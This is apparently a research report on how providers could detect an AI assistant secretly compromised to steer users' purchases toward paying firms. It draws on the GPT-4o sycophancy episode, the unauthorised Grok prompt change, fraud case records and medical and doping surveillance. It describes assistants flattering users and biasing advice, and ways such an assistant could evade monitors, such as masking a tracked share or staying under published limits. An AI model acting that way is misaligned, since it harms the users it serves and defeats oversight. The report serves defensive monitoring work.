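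OpenAI's checks before the release had missed the problem. The update did well on standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update because the other results were good. The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signal, which OpenAI believed had weakened its protection against flattery.

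The other episode is closer to a compromised assistant, because somebody deliberately altered it without permission. Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users' questions publicly on the social network X. According to xAI, an unauthorised change to Grok's hidden instructions took effect at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025. The change bypassed the company's review process and directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's salary. Users and journalists noticed the same day, and xAI published its explanation the next day.

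In both cases, the change reached a very large number of users at once and appeared in conversations where it plainly didn't belong. Users could compare the assistant's behavior with how it had behaved a few days earlier, and because Grok's answers were public, people could also compare them with one another. An instruction to prefer one bank when two savings accounts are about equally good would have none of these features, so if the person who altered Grok had written that instead, users would have seen nothing strange to post about.

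The GPT-4o episode also suggests that people notice a sudden jump in flattery more easily than a steady level of it. OpenAI withdrew the April update within days, but Moore and colleagues found flattery throughout their participants' logs, and GPT-5 showed it too. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* points out that OpenAI also introduced memory across conversations that April, so even a clear rise in harm from that month on would be hard to attribute to the update alone.

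xAI responded by promising to publish Grok's instructions, to stop employees from changing them without review, and to have a team watch Grok's answers around the clock. The review should be the most useful of these against slow extraction. A reliable record of every change would expose a subtle instruction as readily as a crude one, because it doesn't depend on anybody noticing the effects. Such a record covers only the instructions, though. Somebody could still alter the weights, the shopping search or a user's saved notes, and outsiders can't easily check that the published instructions are the ones in use.

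Companies have also found gradual problems through testing. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, 2026) describes a test that OpenAI published in October 2025, which used conversations of up to 40 turns about suicide and self-harm. The August version of GPT-5 gave desirable replies less often as the conversations grew longer, while the October version was more stable. A test that scored only short exchanges would have missed most of this decline. Morrin therefore wants evaluators to report how a model's behaviour changes from turn to turn instead of grading its last reply.

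### What privacy allows a provider to link

Following users over months requires records that a provider may have promised not to keep. Anthropic, for example, keeps most conversations with Claude for only a limited period. If a provider deleted everything after 30 days, a monitor would have access to about 40 of Carol's conversations at a time, of which two on average would be harmful.

A provider could delete the text and keep only counts, such as how often the assistant recommended each firm for each kind of purchase every week. These counts would be enough to test for a bias in the model's weights, which affects every user, and they need not include users' names. Very small counts could still identify someone who had bought something unusual, so the provider would have to combine or discard them.

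Anonymous totals work less well when only some users have a compromised assistant, because everyone else's recommendations dilute the bias. If many unrelated companies plant notes, the totals might never show a bias. The provider would then have to keep a separate record for each account, perhaps under a code that its staff couldn't trace to a person.

Summaries of groups have a similar drawback. Anthropic's researchers could learn that some users had come to rely on Claude for every decision without learning who they were, which protects those users but makes it impossible to contact them. The summaries also lose detail. One might accurately report that the assistant "compared several banks and recommended one", but that would be of no use to an investigator. Sharma and colleagues also found that some summaries were not entirely faithful to the conversations.

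Users can give researchers permission to see more data. Morrin proposes that patients donate their chat transcripts and let researchers link them to their health records, because a transcript alone often can't show whether someone came to harm. Two people can write much the same words in very different states of mind. The proposed safeguards include removing identifying details, storing them separately, and letting researchers work only in a secure environment. To study slow extraction, researchers could similarly link conversations to receipts and bank statements. Carol's statement would show what she paid for the flight, and records of past fares would show what she could have paid.

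Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymised records of harm with independent researchers, including borderline cases in which nobody reported harm. These cases would be especially useful for detecting slow extraction, where no single conversation is likely to be worse than borderline.

Users could also take part in the audit. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (Cha, 2026) proposes letting users mark a reply as harmful when they receive it, explain why if they wish, and see how others in a similar position have described the same problem. They could change their minds later or decline to take part. Nobody has yet tested the proposal.

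Cha worries about the burden on users whose needs differ from what the assistant expects. They would have to correct it more often and reveal more about themselves to be understood. Their effort might also change nothing, since the company decides whether to act on what they report.

A more basic difficulty with slow extraction is that Cha's proposal is about harms people can recognise and feel, and Carol felt nothing when the assistant recommended a bank. She would need something to prompt her, such as a program on her own computer that compared the assistant's recommendations with her receipts and current prices. The provider's retention limits wouldn't apply to copies she kept herself. Her history would still be too short to reveal even a large bias, but she and other users could send an auditor only the number of times their assistants had recommended each firm. The auditor could pool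 these counts without reading any conversations.

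## Case records of slow and small-sum fraud

Investigators have records of frauds carried out slowly or in sums too small to notice, including how long they lasted, how much they cost and how they were discovered. Nobody has comparable records for compromised AI assistants.

### Eighty cases from the Secret Service

*Insider Threat Study* (Cummings, Lewellen and colleagues, 2012) examined 80 frauds, most of them against US banks and other financial firms. The researchers, at Carnegie Mellon University, took the cases from the files of the US Secret Service, which investigates financial crime. Insiders, such as employees and contractors, committed 67 of the frauds. Outsiders committed the other 13, which served as a rough comparison.

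The researchers included a case only if an insider had used information technology against a US organisation and a conviction, a confession or similarly reliable evidence supported the facts. They also needed a detailed file on the case. They excluded bank tellers who had simply taken cash from a drawer.

The files gave the main dates for 47 insiders. On average, they had worked for their employer for more than five years before their first known fraud, which then went undetected for almost 32 months. A monitor could use those first five years as a baseline of honest behavior, but it would have no such baseline for an assistant compromised from the start.

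Cummings and colleagues conclude that "low and slow" criminals did more damage. Schemes shorter than 32 months cost an average of about $382,750, and longer ones about $479,000. This evidence is weak because averages over so few cases depend heavily on the largest ones. The figures evidently exclude a $28 million fraud in the files, which alone would have pushed either average above $700,000. The researchers also say the data show no definitive correlation between duration and loss. The long schemes took less per month, which may be why they attracted less attention. For example, a rule that managers must approve transfers above $10,000 won't stop an employee who takes $2,000 at a time.

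How long insiders went undetected also varied by job. Six accountants went undetected for an average of 41 months, compared with 10 months for 14 customer service employees. Cummings and colleagues suggest that customer service work was easier to audit, while accountants were often the first and last people to check the books. An assistant that chooses Carol's flight and writes the only explanation of that choice is in much the same position as the accountants.

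One of the accountants alone kept the books of two clients, including a staffing agency her supervisor owned. She added an invented employee to the agency's payroll and collected that person's wages for six years. Several times she also wrote fraudulent cheques and paid them into her own accounts. She took more than $100,000 in all, or about $1,400 a month. The scheme ended when the supervisor, who was preparing to buy a house, found a large amount of cash missing from one of the agency's accounts. The accountant confessed and went to prison for 15 months.

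A reviewer checking a single payroll payment would have seen an ordinary wage going to a name on the list. Reading six years of payments might not have helped either, since real employees also receive regular wages. To find the fraud, someone had to compare the payroll with a record the accountant didn't control, such as a list of the people who actually worked at the agency. Linking Carol's conversations over six months has the same limitation unless the monitor also has other shops' prices or a list of who pays commission.

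Among the files that recorded how a fraud was detected, audits accounted for 41% of cases, customer complaints, colleagues' suspicions and other non-technical means for 39%, and fraud-detection software for only 6%. Nearly half the files lacked this information, so the 6% represents just a few cases. Cummings and colleagues also note that software may have stopped other frauds before they did any damage, in which case the Secret Service would never have opened a file.

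Complaints were useful only if somebody acted on them. In another case, a temporary bank employee stole 12 bags of customers' cash deposits, worth more than $92,000, over three months. All 12 customers complained that their money hadn't reached their accounts, but the bank investigated only after the twelfth complaint. The customers knew exactly how much was missing. A provider that received 12 vague complaints about the flights an assistant chose would have much less reason to connect them.

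### Tips and data monitoring

*Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), is a larger and more recent collection. It covers 2,402 cases from around the world in which people defrauded the organisations they worked for. ACFE members investigated these cases between January 2024 and September 2025.

The median fraud lasted 12 months before detection, down from 18 months in the 2016 edition. The 12-month figure isn't directly comparable with the 32 months in the Secret Service cases, which is an average and comes almost entirely from frauds that ended in a conviction. In the newer data, the median loss was $40,000 for frauds that lasted up to six months and $1.115 million for those that lasted more than five years.

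False expense claims are perhaps the closest match to slow extraction, because each claim is small and comes with a plausible reason. They cost a median of $1,900 a month and lasted 18 months, compared with 12 months for the typical fraud. The plausible reason may matter more than the small amount, since thefts through false refunds and similar tricks at the till cost even less per month but lasted only 12 months.

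Tips uncovered 43% of the frauds, nearly three times as many as internal audit, the next most common method. Automated data monitoring uncovered at most 5%. Employees supplied 55% of the tips and customers 21%, so customers' tips uncovered about 9% of all the frauds.

Employees' tips could also help expose a compromised assistant, depending on who altered it. If the company altered it to earn commissions, its engineers, sales staff and accountants might all know something. An engineer acting alone might tell nobody, and most of the insiders Cummings and colleagues studied had no known accomplice. However, owners and executives can also hide a fraud for longer. In ACFE's cases, their frauds lasted a median of 23 months, compared with 8 months for those by ordinary employees.

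Organisations that proactively monitored and analysed their data had a median loss of $70,000 and a median fraud duration of 9 months, compared with $150,000 and 16 months for organisations that didn't. ACFE says such controls are "associated with" lower losses and quicker detection, not that they cause them.

The organisations that monitored their data probably differed from the others in many ways. Of those with at least 100 employees, 58% monitored their data, compared with 17% of smaller ones. The larger organisations were also far more likely to have a tip hotline and an internal audit department. Size alone explains little of the difference in losses, since median losses were similar in organisations of every size, but good management could both reduce losses and lead an organisation to adopt monitoring. Median losses were 53% lower at organisations that monitored their data, but they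 were also 50% lower at those with a code of conduct, which can't detect fraud.

Monitoring can also lower the median loss without saving any money. Suppose a company discovers three frauds that cost it $50,000, $150,000 and $300,000, for a median of $150,000. If monitoring also finds two $20,000 thefts that the company would otherwise have missed, the median falls to $50,000, even though the other three frauds cost as much as before. The average loss per detected case would likewise be a poor way to judge a monitor for slow extraction, because a good monitor would find many tiny losses.

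### A million small charges

In March 2010, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked a court to stop a scheme that had been charging strangers' payment cards since at least 2006. The case is known as API Trade, after one of the companies involved. According to the court filing, *Federal Trade Commission's Memorandum in Support of Its Ex Parte Motion* (2010), the scheme had taken over $10 million from more than 1.3 million cards. Each charge was between 20 cents and $10, and the fraudsters usually charged a card only once.

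Few victims contested the charges. Computerwoche's *FTC says scammers stole millions using virtual companies* puts the total slightly lower, at $9.5 million from 1.35 million cards, or about $7 each. It reports that victims noticed only 78,724 of the charges and left about 94% uncontested. *Stealing $10 Million, 20 cents at a time* (Warner, 2010) puts the uncontested share at 90%. So between 6% and 10% of victims objected, but only about one in 1,300 complained to the FTC. Those who called the number on their card statement reached a dead line or a recording asking them to leave a message, and nobody called back.

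The scheme survived for four years despite nearly 79,000 objections, partly because it spread the charges over more than 100 invented merchants, with names such as Adele Services. Each merchant averaged roughly 700 objections, and many of those would have gone to different card issuers. An issuer could refund a $7 charge and cancel the card without asking how many other people had paid the same merchant. Some victims made the connection themselves. The FTC cites a newspaper article from early 2009 reporting that customers across the country were posting on complaint websites about mysterious charges of around 25 cents from Adele Services.

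The merchants had little in common on paper. The fraudsters gave each one a website, an office address, a telephone number and the tax number of a real company with a similar name. They also listed a different "owner" for each, using a person's identity without their knowledge. They used different internet connections to apply online to process card payments.

The invented merchants were connected by their bank accounts and phone lines. The fraudsters had recruited at least 14 people in the United States through spam emails offering work as a finance manager. These recruits set up 16 companies and opened bank accounts for them. The takings from all the merchants went into these accounts, and the recruits then wired the money to six countries in eastern Europe and central Asia. The fraudsters also used debit cards from the same accounts to pay for the merchants' office addresses and telephone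 services. The merchants' toll-free numbers all forwarded calls to a mobile phone registered in Belarus.

Computerwoche reports that 110 of the 116 fake merchant accounts were with First Data, a large card-payment processor, although the fraudsters had got past its checks on new merchants. That put First Data in a good position to see much of the fraud. Warner argues that investigators need data mining to work on a case with 1.3 million card charges. An assistant's provider is in a position similar to First Data's because every recommendation passes through its systems.

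Even so, slow extraction would be harder to prove. Carol lost an average of $18 in each harmful conversation, more than twice the average API Trade charge, but she agreed to every purchase. A victim of API Trade could say for certain that they had never bought anything from Adele Services. Once investigators confirm one false charge, they have reason to suspect every other charge paid into the same bank account. Carol's vacuum cleaner arrived and worked, so her purchase gives investigators no reason to suspect anyone else's.

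### Predicting which firms will commit fraud

Monitors can look for signs of fraud risk before a suspicious transaction appears. Dimmock and Gerken (2012), in *Predicting fraud by investment managers*, tested whether investors could have identified dishonest firms from information already on file. Investment managers in the United States must disclose matters such as past legal violations, conflicts of interest and who monitors them to the financial regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission. The researchers used these disclosures to estimate each firm's risk of fraud.

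An investor who avoided the riskiest 5% of firms would have avoided 29% of the frauds and more than 40% of the money lost. Fraud is rare, so the false positive rate is only slightly below 5%. If 100 of 10,000 firms were fraudulent, the method would flag 500 firms and catch 29 of the frauds, so about 6% of the flagged firms would be fraudulent. An investor loses little by avoiding 500 firms, since there are plenty of others and the researchers found no sign that riskier firms offered better returns or lower fees. A regulator could use the results to decide which firms to inspect first, but not to accuse all 500 of fraud.

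An investigator can't use a score like this to judge whether a particular transaction was honest. This is partly an advantage, because a fraudster doesn't change the score by making every transaction look normal. The score also uses different information than an LLM judge reading conversations does, so the two would be less likely to make the same mistakes.

Dimmock, Farizo and Gerken (2018) tested the model on frauds discovered after the original article and found that it still had significant predictive power. Fraud by rogue employees was easier to predict than fraud by a whole firm, though both were predictable to some extent. If the same holds for assistants, a provider that tampered with its own product would be harder to identify in advance than a provider whose rogue employee tampered with it.

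Nobody could build such a model for assistants yet. It would need many providers to make the same disclosures, such as who pays them commission and who can change the assistant's instructions, and enough known cases to learn which disclosures matter. The register of commercial goals that Jiang and colleagues suggest could supply some of these disclosures. Until there are cases to learn from, an auditor could still use conflicts of interest to decide which assistants to test first, but would have to guess how much weight to give each conflict.

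### Frauds that never reach the files

All these records leave out frauds that nobody discovered. If half of all frauds never come to light, the 12-month median covers only the half that were discovered, and a typical fraudster might never be caught. The shares for tips and audits also cover only discovered frauds, and a method that works well on noticeable frauds may be useless against the rest.

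Even when small frauds are discovered, they are often missing from case records. Cummings and colleagues acknowledge that relying on prosecuted cases may have biased their sample, because prosecutors and victims may not think a small loss is worth pursuing. In ACFE's data, organisations referred 54% of cases to the police or other authorities, and 72% of those referrals led to a conviction, so about 39% of all cases ended in one. Of the organisations that made no referral, 35% cited fear of bad publicity. A provider that discovered its assistant had been quietly overcharging people would have the same reason to keep the case out of the public record.

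The files also contain few honest people for comparison. ACFE reports that 84% of fraudsters had shown at least one behavioural warning sign, but nobody can calculate the precision of these signs without knowing how many honest employees also show them.

Dimmock and Gerken compared fraudulent firms with others, but some of the others may have been committing undetected fraud. Regulators may also look harder at firms with past violations and so find more fraud there, which would make past violations look like a better predictor than they are. Testing the model on later cases doesn't remove this problem, because those cases also include only detected fraud.

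So the records show how long a slow fraud can last, but they can't tell a provider how likely it is to catch one.

### Following the money to the beneficiary

The bank accounts in the API Trade case suggest a way to detect a compromised assistant without judging its advice. A monitor could identify who gains from the recommendations and check whether apparently unrelated gains go to the same place.

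| What connected the API Trade charges | What might connect an assistant's recommendations | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Over 100 merchants' takings went to 16 companies' accounts | Carol's shops, bank, phone company and app maker all pay commission to one network | A regulator that can demand contracts and bank records |
| Debit cards on those accounts paid for the merchants' offices and phones | One customer pays for several websites that plant notes in assistants' memory | Web hosts and payment companies |
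| Toll-free numbers forwarded to one mobile phone | Links to different shops carry the same referral code | The provider, an outside auditor or Carol herself |
| One processor handled 110 of the 116 merchant accounts | One provider's systems handle all the recommendations | The provider |

The referral codes would be the easiest place to start. Online shops often use a code in the link to work out whom to pay for sending a customer. Software could extract these codes from every link an assistant gives and count the recommendations for each code, even if the shops had nothing else in common. A beneficiary could hide by having each shop use a different code or by collecting a flat monthly fee, but an investigator with legal powers could still find the payments between the companies.

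Knowing who pays whom would also make the statistics much easier. In the earlier calculation, finding an unknown group of five partners among 10,000 firms took about 1,600 recommendations and more tests than any computer could run. A monitor with a list of 100 referral networks and their members could run one test per network. With the same 1% chance of a false accusation and the same rise from 20% to 30% in the partners' combined share, it would need about 330 recommendations.

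A popular referral network with many good shops will earn a lot even from uncompromised assistants, so a large gain doesn't prove tampering. Looking at who gained narrows the search, but investigators still have to show that the assistant's advice changed, for example by comparing it with a trusted version's.

Some compromised assistants would leave no useful money trail. The companies that Microsoft caught planting notes in assistants' memory stood to gain ordinary sales, and a customer's payment to a shop looks the same whether or not a planted note led to it. A foreign government might want influence instead of money. If a provider made its users more dependent on the assistant, its gain would be hidden among normal subscription fees. Carol's largest loss, the $48 in interest, never appeared as a payment. A stockbroker who trades too often leaves a record of the trades in the client's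 account, but Carol's bank statement doesn't show who earned a commission from the advice she followed.

When an insider is responsible, the insider's gains might be easier to find than the users' losses. Cummings and colleagues recommend that firms look for unexplained financial gains when they periodically re-examine employees. A provider could do this for the few people who can change the model's weights, its hidden instructions or the shopping search. The checks would be intrusive and would miss a beneficiary who secretly paid the employee or broke in from outside, but they wouldn't depend on anyone noticing that a flight was slightly overpriced.

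Tracing the money may also stop a scheme before anyone knows who is behind it. When the FTC announced the API Trade case in June 2010, it hadn't identified the people in charge, but a court had already frozen the companies' assets and ordered the scheme to stop. Similarly, a provider that traced an unexplained bias to one referral network could remove the network's links and switch to a trusted version of the assistant while investigating who had altered the current one.

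## Long-running surveillance in brokerage, medicine and sport

The fraud files contain only schemes that somebody noticed. Regulators and researchers have also followed the records of ordinary brokers, doctors and athletes for years, looking for harm that no single trade, death or blood sample reveals. Like them, an assistant's provider would have to choose what to treat as normal. US regulators compare a brokerage account with a fixed limit, researchers in Britain compared each doctor with other doctors, and anti-doping authorities compare an athlete's samples with the same athlete's earlier ones.

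### Fixed limits on trading

A stockbroker on commission earns money from every trade a customer makes, whether or not the customer gains. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokerage firms, calls trading excessive when it earns the broker commissions but isn't in the customer's interest. Excessive trading becomes the offence of churning if the broker also intends to defraud the customer or recklessly disregards the customer's interests. Each trade can still have a sensible reason, since there is always some argument for swapping one share for another.

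US law therefore sets a standard for the whole series of trades. The current rule, *Regulation best interest* in the eCFR (the online version of US federal regulations), covers recommendations to people who invest for themselves or their households. A broker must have a reasonable basis to believe that a series of recommended trades, taken together, is not excessive and is in the customer's best interest, even if each trade would be acceptable on its own. An older FINRA rule based on the same idea still covers customers such as pension funds.

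FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 18-13* (2018) defines two ratios for judging a series. Over a year, they are:

turnover rate = total purchases / average month-end investment, excluding borrowed money

cost-to-equity ratio = commissions and other costs / customer's average equity

Suppose an account averages $50,000 and has $300,000 of purchases and $10,000 of costs in a year. Its turnover rate is 300,000 / 50,000 = 6, so the broker has in effect replaced everything in it six times. Its cost-to-equity ratio is 10,000 / 50,000 = 20%, so the investments must gain 20% before the customer makes any money. FINRA treats both levels as general signs of excessive trading.

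Each trade in this account could look normal. If the broker bought shares in twelve lots of $25,000 and sold them in twelve lots of the same size, each of the 24 trades would cost about $417, or 1.7% of the money traded.

FINRA says that no single test defines excessive trading, and past decisions have depended on the customer. In one, a turnover rate of 3.21 and a cost-to-equity ratio of 8.7% counted as excessive for customers with conservative aims. In another, a turnover rate of 9.6 was acceptable because the customers wanted to speculate and could afford losses.

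### A firm that checked every order

A brokerage firm can review every order and still miss their total cost. FINRA's *Order Accepting Offer of Settlement* (2026) concerns 20 customers of the New York firm Reid & Rudiger between February 2018 and October 2023. Two brokers repeatedly advised them to sell large holdings in well-known companies and buy others, usually after one to three months. The brokers generally charged between 2% and 4% on the sale and again on the purchase. Turnover rates ran from 6.92 to 17.33 and cost-to-equity ratios from about 35% to 112%. The customers paid nearly $2.2 million in costs and lost more than $2.7 million. In one account, the shares rose in value overall, but costs exceeded the gain. The firm and the people involved accepted these findings without admitting or denying them.

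Under the firm's procedures, a supervisor checked each order before the trade, and the head of compliance then reviewed daily and monthly lists of trades. The supervisor was supposed to look at the account's transactions and costs for up to the previous two years. In almost six years, these reviews never led to an investigation of any of the 20 accounts. One supervisor looked at commissions only to check that a sale and the purchase it funded did not together cost more than 5%. A customer who replaced a whole portfolio six times a year, at 4.9% each time, would pass that check every time and pay about 29% a year in commissions.

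The firm had the long records that a reviewer who sees only one conversation lacks, but nobody divided the costs by the size of the account. The company that processed the firm's trades offered reports containing both ratios, but the firm never asked for them. A provider could make the same mistake by giving reviewers Carol's full history without telling them what to count.

FINRA's examiners did calculate the ratios. In March 2018 they sent the firm a list of 15 accounts that had exceeded both warning levels in the year to March 2017. Seven of those accounts were among the 20 in the later case. One year of data had been enough to flag the accounts, but the list went to a firm whose chief executive was the broker for at least seven of the 15. FINRA filed its complaint in March 2026, and in June it expelled the firm and barred both brokers.

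Until 2020, FINRA also had to prove that the broker controlled the account, at least in practice. FINRA objected in its 2018 notice that this in effect made customers admit they could not judge the advice they had followed, and it later dropped the requirement. The same reasoning applies to Carol, whose approval of every purchase doesn't settle whether the whole series served her interests.

### Comparing a doctor with other doctors

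Harold Shipman, a family doctor in England, murdered patients, most of them older women, between 1975 and 1998. A public inquiry counted 215 confirmed victims and 45 probable ones. *Shipman's statistical legacy* (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004) describes an 81-year-old with a bad chest who died in January 1986, just after Shipman was due to visit. No one concluded that he had killed her until 16 years later.

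After Shipman's conviction, Richard Baker compared the number of death certificates Shipman had signed for patients who died at home or in his practice with the number expected from other local doctors. By 1998, Shipman had signed certificates for 175 more women and 49 more men aged 65 or over than expected. A year after Baker's report, the inquiry confirmed almost exactly that many victims in the same age group. Baker had measured the total harm without judging any particular death. A provider could estimate a compromised assistant's total harm to its users in the same way.

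Baker already knew to examine Shipman. *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests* (Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues, 2003) examines whether monitoring could have caught him earlier. It uses a version of Wald's test that allows for each patient's expected risk of death, applied to records of Shipman's patients aged 65 and over from 1979 to 1997. The test would have raised an alarm in either 1985 or 1997, depending on the data source and the comparison used. By the end of 1985 Shipman had killed about 64 people, and most of his eventual victims were still alive. An alarm in 1997 would have come only a year before his arrest.

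The 12-year gap is a warning for anyone who monitors assistants, because the statistical method was the same in both cases. Even the 1985 alarm was only theoretical because, as Spiegelhalter and Best point out, nobody at the time had data on death rates among individual family doctors' patients.

### The other doctors on the list

Testing a method on a known murderer can't show how many innocent doctors it would flag. Aylin, Best and colleagues examined this in *Following Shipman* (2003), using annual deaths among the patients of 1,009 family doctors in five English health authorities from 1993 to 1999. They gave each doctor a CUSUM chart and chose alarm thresholds that allowed for testing so many doctors at once.

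Death rates varied more than thirtyfold between doctors, even after adjusting for patients' ages. The records contained little about how ill the patients were, so the researchers widened the range of variation they counted as normal on the charts. This is a practical way to handle not knowing the honest rate exactly, but it also makes real harm harder to see.

Shipman and 32 other doctors crossed a threshold designed to detect a rise of two standard deviations. Aylin and colleagues estimated that this threshold would catch 97% of doctors with such a rise, with a false alarm rate of 5%. In Spiegelhalter and Best's charts from the same pilot, only Shipman and 11 others crossed the line, presumably because it was stricter. For those 11, a substantial proportion of deaths occurred in care homes, which probably explained their high death rates.

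If Shipman was the only murderer in the group, precision was about 3% when the charts flagged 33 doctors and 8% when they flagged 12. England and Wales had at least 27,000 family doctors, so at the same rates the charts would have flagged about 300 to 860 innocent ones.

Combining several years of data helps rule out bad luck, but not innocent causes that persist from year to year. According to *Could maths have caught Shipman* in the maths magazine Plus, Shipman had around 10 more deaths a year than expected in the early 1990s, which put him 1.7 standard deviations above the average. If doctors' scores follow a normal distribution, about one honest doctor in 22 would score that high in any one year. Only about one in 3,000 would average 1.7 over four years, provided that each year's luck is independent. But a doctor who looks after a care home has more deaths every year, so the excess keeps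 adding up just as it would for a murderer. Monitoring AI assistants would run into the same problem if an assistant had an innocent preference for a well-known brand.

Peer comparison also weakens when the records don't separate the culprit from everyone else. Since 2004, British patients have registered with a practice instead of an individual doctor. If Shipman had shared a practice with three honest doctors who each had as many patients as he did, chance variation in the combined total would have been twice as large as in his own, and his 10 extra deaths would have put the total only about 0.85 standard deviations above normal. Anonymous totals for all of an assistant's users have the same drawback.

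English hospitals have had this kind of monitoring since 2007. *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* describes how a group at Imperial College runs monthly CUSUM charts on deaths for 122 diagnoses and procedures. The researchers assess each alert before writing to the hospital. Soon after the system started, its alerts helped trigger the first investigation of Stafford Hospital, which uncovered severe failings in emergency care.

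However, the number of charts can overwhelm investigators. *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation* (Spiegelhalter, 2011) discusses monitoring more than 200,000 indicators of excess deaths at once. If each had a one in 1,000 chance of a false alarm in a given month, investigators would have to look into about 200 false alarms a month. A provider that followed 10,000 firms in 20 kinds of purchase would also have 200,000 charts.

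### Predicting an athlete's normal range

Erythropoietin, or EPO, is a hormone that makes the body produce more red blood cells. Endurance athletes who inject it can carry more oxygen to their muscles. Laboratories can test for EPO directly, but *Future opportunities for the Athlete Biological Passport* notes that some substances are detectable only briefly. Since 2009, the World Anti-Doping Agency has therefore also used the Athlete Biological Passport, a series of measurements that shows how doping affects the athlete's blood. The agency added a second set of measurements, for steroids, in 2014.

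*The Specificities of Elite Female Athletes* explains that the passport sets a range for each athlete from population data and the athlete's own earlier results. The range starts wide because healthy people differ a great deal, then narrows and moves towards the athlete's usual level with each new sample. Anti-doping officials look at samples that fall outside it.

A simplified version shows how the prediction works. Suppose the population average is μ, athletes differ from one another with a standard deviation of τ, and one athlete's readings vary from day to day with a standard deviation of σ. After *n* samples with an average of *m*, the predicted centre for the next reading is

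(μ/τ² + nm/σ²) / (1/τ² + n/σ²),

and a 99% range extends on either side of it by

2.58 × √(σ² + 1 / (1/τ² + n/σ²)).

With invented figures for haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen, let μ be 150 grams per litre, τ be 10 and σ be 5. The range for a new athlete runs from about 121 to 179. After four samples that average 140, it narrows to about 126 to 155. A reading of 160 would therefore pass in an athlete's first sample but raise an alarm in this athlete's fifth.

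A slow increase can reach a much higher level before it is flagged. If the same athlete started at 140 and rose by 2 grams per litre with every sample, the thirteenth reading would be 164 and would still pass. Each higher reading raises the predicted centre, so the athlete's earlier doping makes the next increase look more normal. The fourteenth reading, 166, would raise the alarm because the average still includes the early samples. If the baseline dropped old samples, the increase might never raise an alarm.

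### Doses too small to see

Cyclists and other athletes responded to better tests by taking very small, frequent doses. The review *Altitude and Erythropoietin* describes an experiment in which Ashenden and colleagues gave EPO to 10 athletes twice a week for eight weeks, at 20 to 30 international units per kilogram of body weight. The passport flagged none of them, even though their total haemoglobin rose by up to 10%. A 5% rise is enough to improve performance at sea level.

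Ten people are too few to prove that the passport never catches such doses. If it caught a quarter of athletes who took them, there would still be about a 6% chance of it catching none in a group of ten. The experiment also included no samples from after the injections stopped, when the body makes fewer red cells of its own and the passport might have detected the change.

Larger doses are easier to catch. *Sensitivity and specificity of detection methods for erythropoietin doping in cyclists* reports a trial in which the passport had a recall of 91.3%. The researchers expected lower recall in real use, where athletes may take less and testers don't know when the last injection was. They also cite a study in which every participant had at least one suspicious result, but those participants started on 250 units per kilogram three times a week, at least 12 times the weekly dose in Ashenden's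 experiment. Similarly, the recall of a monitor for an AI assistant means little unless it is reported with the size of the bias tested.

Athletes can also use one small manipulation to hide a larger one. A blood transfusion makes the body produce fewer young red cells, which looks suspicious in the passport. A dose of EPO too small for a direct test to detect brings their number back up. Similarly, if the designer of a compromised assistant knew that the provider tracked firm X's share of recommendations, the assistant could recommend X less often for cheap purchases and more often for expensive ones, leaving the share unchanged.

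Researchers have looked for measurements that even small doses change. *Validation of whole-blood transcriptome signature during microdose recombinant human erythropoietin (rHuEpo) administration* reports a trial in which 14 trained people took very small doses. The activity of nine genes changed during the trial and stayed different afterwards. One of those genes also responded to exercise, so an unusual reading for it could have an innocent cause. The equivalent for an assistant would be to measure something closer to the tampering than the recommendation is, such as changes to saved notes or the referral codes in its links.

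*Future opportunities for the Athlete Biological Passport* counts more than 180 doping violations established through the passport and suggests that the passport has also deterred heavier doping. These cases show that it can catch dopers, but not what share of them it catches. If the deterrence is real, it may have worked partly by pushing athletes towards small doses like those in Ashenden's study. That would still be an improvement, since smaller doses presumably help athletes less. An AI provider could likewise reasonably settle for keeping theft by a compromised assistant small.

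### Choosing a baseline for an assistant

These systems monitor reliably recorded data, such as commissions, deaths and blood counts. There is no record of what an honest assistant would have told Carol, so a provider would have to rely on indirect measurements.

| Baseline | What the provider could measure | Effect of a slow start | Who could investigate an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed limit | Overpayment as a share of the money a user spends or saves through the assistant | None on the limit, but a small bias may never reach it | The provider's compliance staff, then a consumer regulator |
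| Peers | Firm X's share of recommendations, compared with other companies' assistants | Little, unless the other assistants change too | An outside auditor who can question all the assistants |
| The assistant's own past | The same share, compared with a range predicted from earlier weeks | The bias becomes part of the predicted range | Engineers with access to old versions and the record of changes |

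A fixed limit like the one in brokerage would be far too loose. Carol lost $221 in six months, or $442 a year. Even measured against her $12,000 in savings alone, ignoring her other spending, that is only 3.7%, while the lowest cost-to-equity ratio that FINRA's notice mentions as excessive is 8.7%. A provider could choose a lower limit, but Priyanshu and colleagues found that untampered models can overspend by more than Carol's assistant did. Brokerage regulators also had decades of court decisions to draw on when they chose 6 and 20%, and no such history exists for assistants. A beneficiary could also use a published limit to work out how much is safe to take. For example, a broker could hold the $50,000 account at 19% and collect $9,500 a year.

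Limits make more sense when we know in advance how an honest assistant would behave. If a partner and a rival offer equally good deals, an honest assistant should choose the partner about half the time. Carol's twelve harmful choices all favoured partners, but six were the same monthly order, which leaves seven separate decisions. If each had been an even choice between a partner and a rival, an honest assistant would choose the partner all seven times in one case out of 128. Such a record would be a reasonable way to choose whose history to check first, but it isn't enough to accuse anyone, since about 780 of 100,000 users with honest assistants would have the same record.

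Comparison with peers is the best protection when harm is already present in the baseline. Shipman had been killing for about four years when the data in the 1985 test began, so a baseline built from his own early records would have counted murders as normal. Comparing him with other doctors avoided this. An assistant compromised at launch also has no clean records of its own, but it can be compared with competing assistants, which may not be compromised.

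Competing assistants have different customers, though, and this could mislead a monitor just as care homes did. An assistant popular with students will recommend different banks from one popular with pensioners. The auditor could remove that difference by sending every assistant the same requests, or could track how the gap between the assistants' recommendations changes over time. *Detecting change in comparison to peers in NHS prescribing data* describes an automated tool that tracks such changes for British medical practices. The tool uses CUSUM charts to find practices whose prescribing has moved away from that of their peers, then checks whether the change persists. A new guideline that every practice follows should not trigger it.

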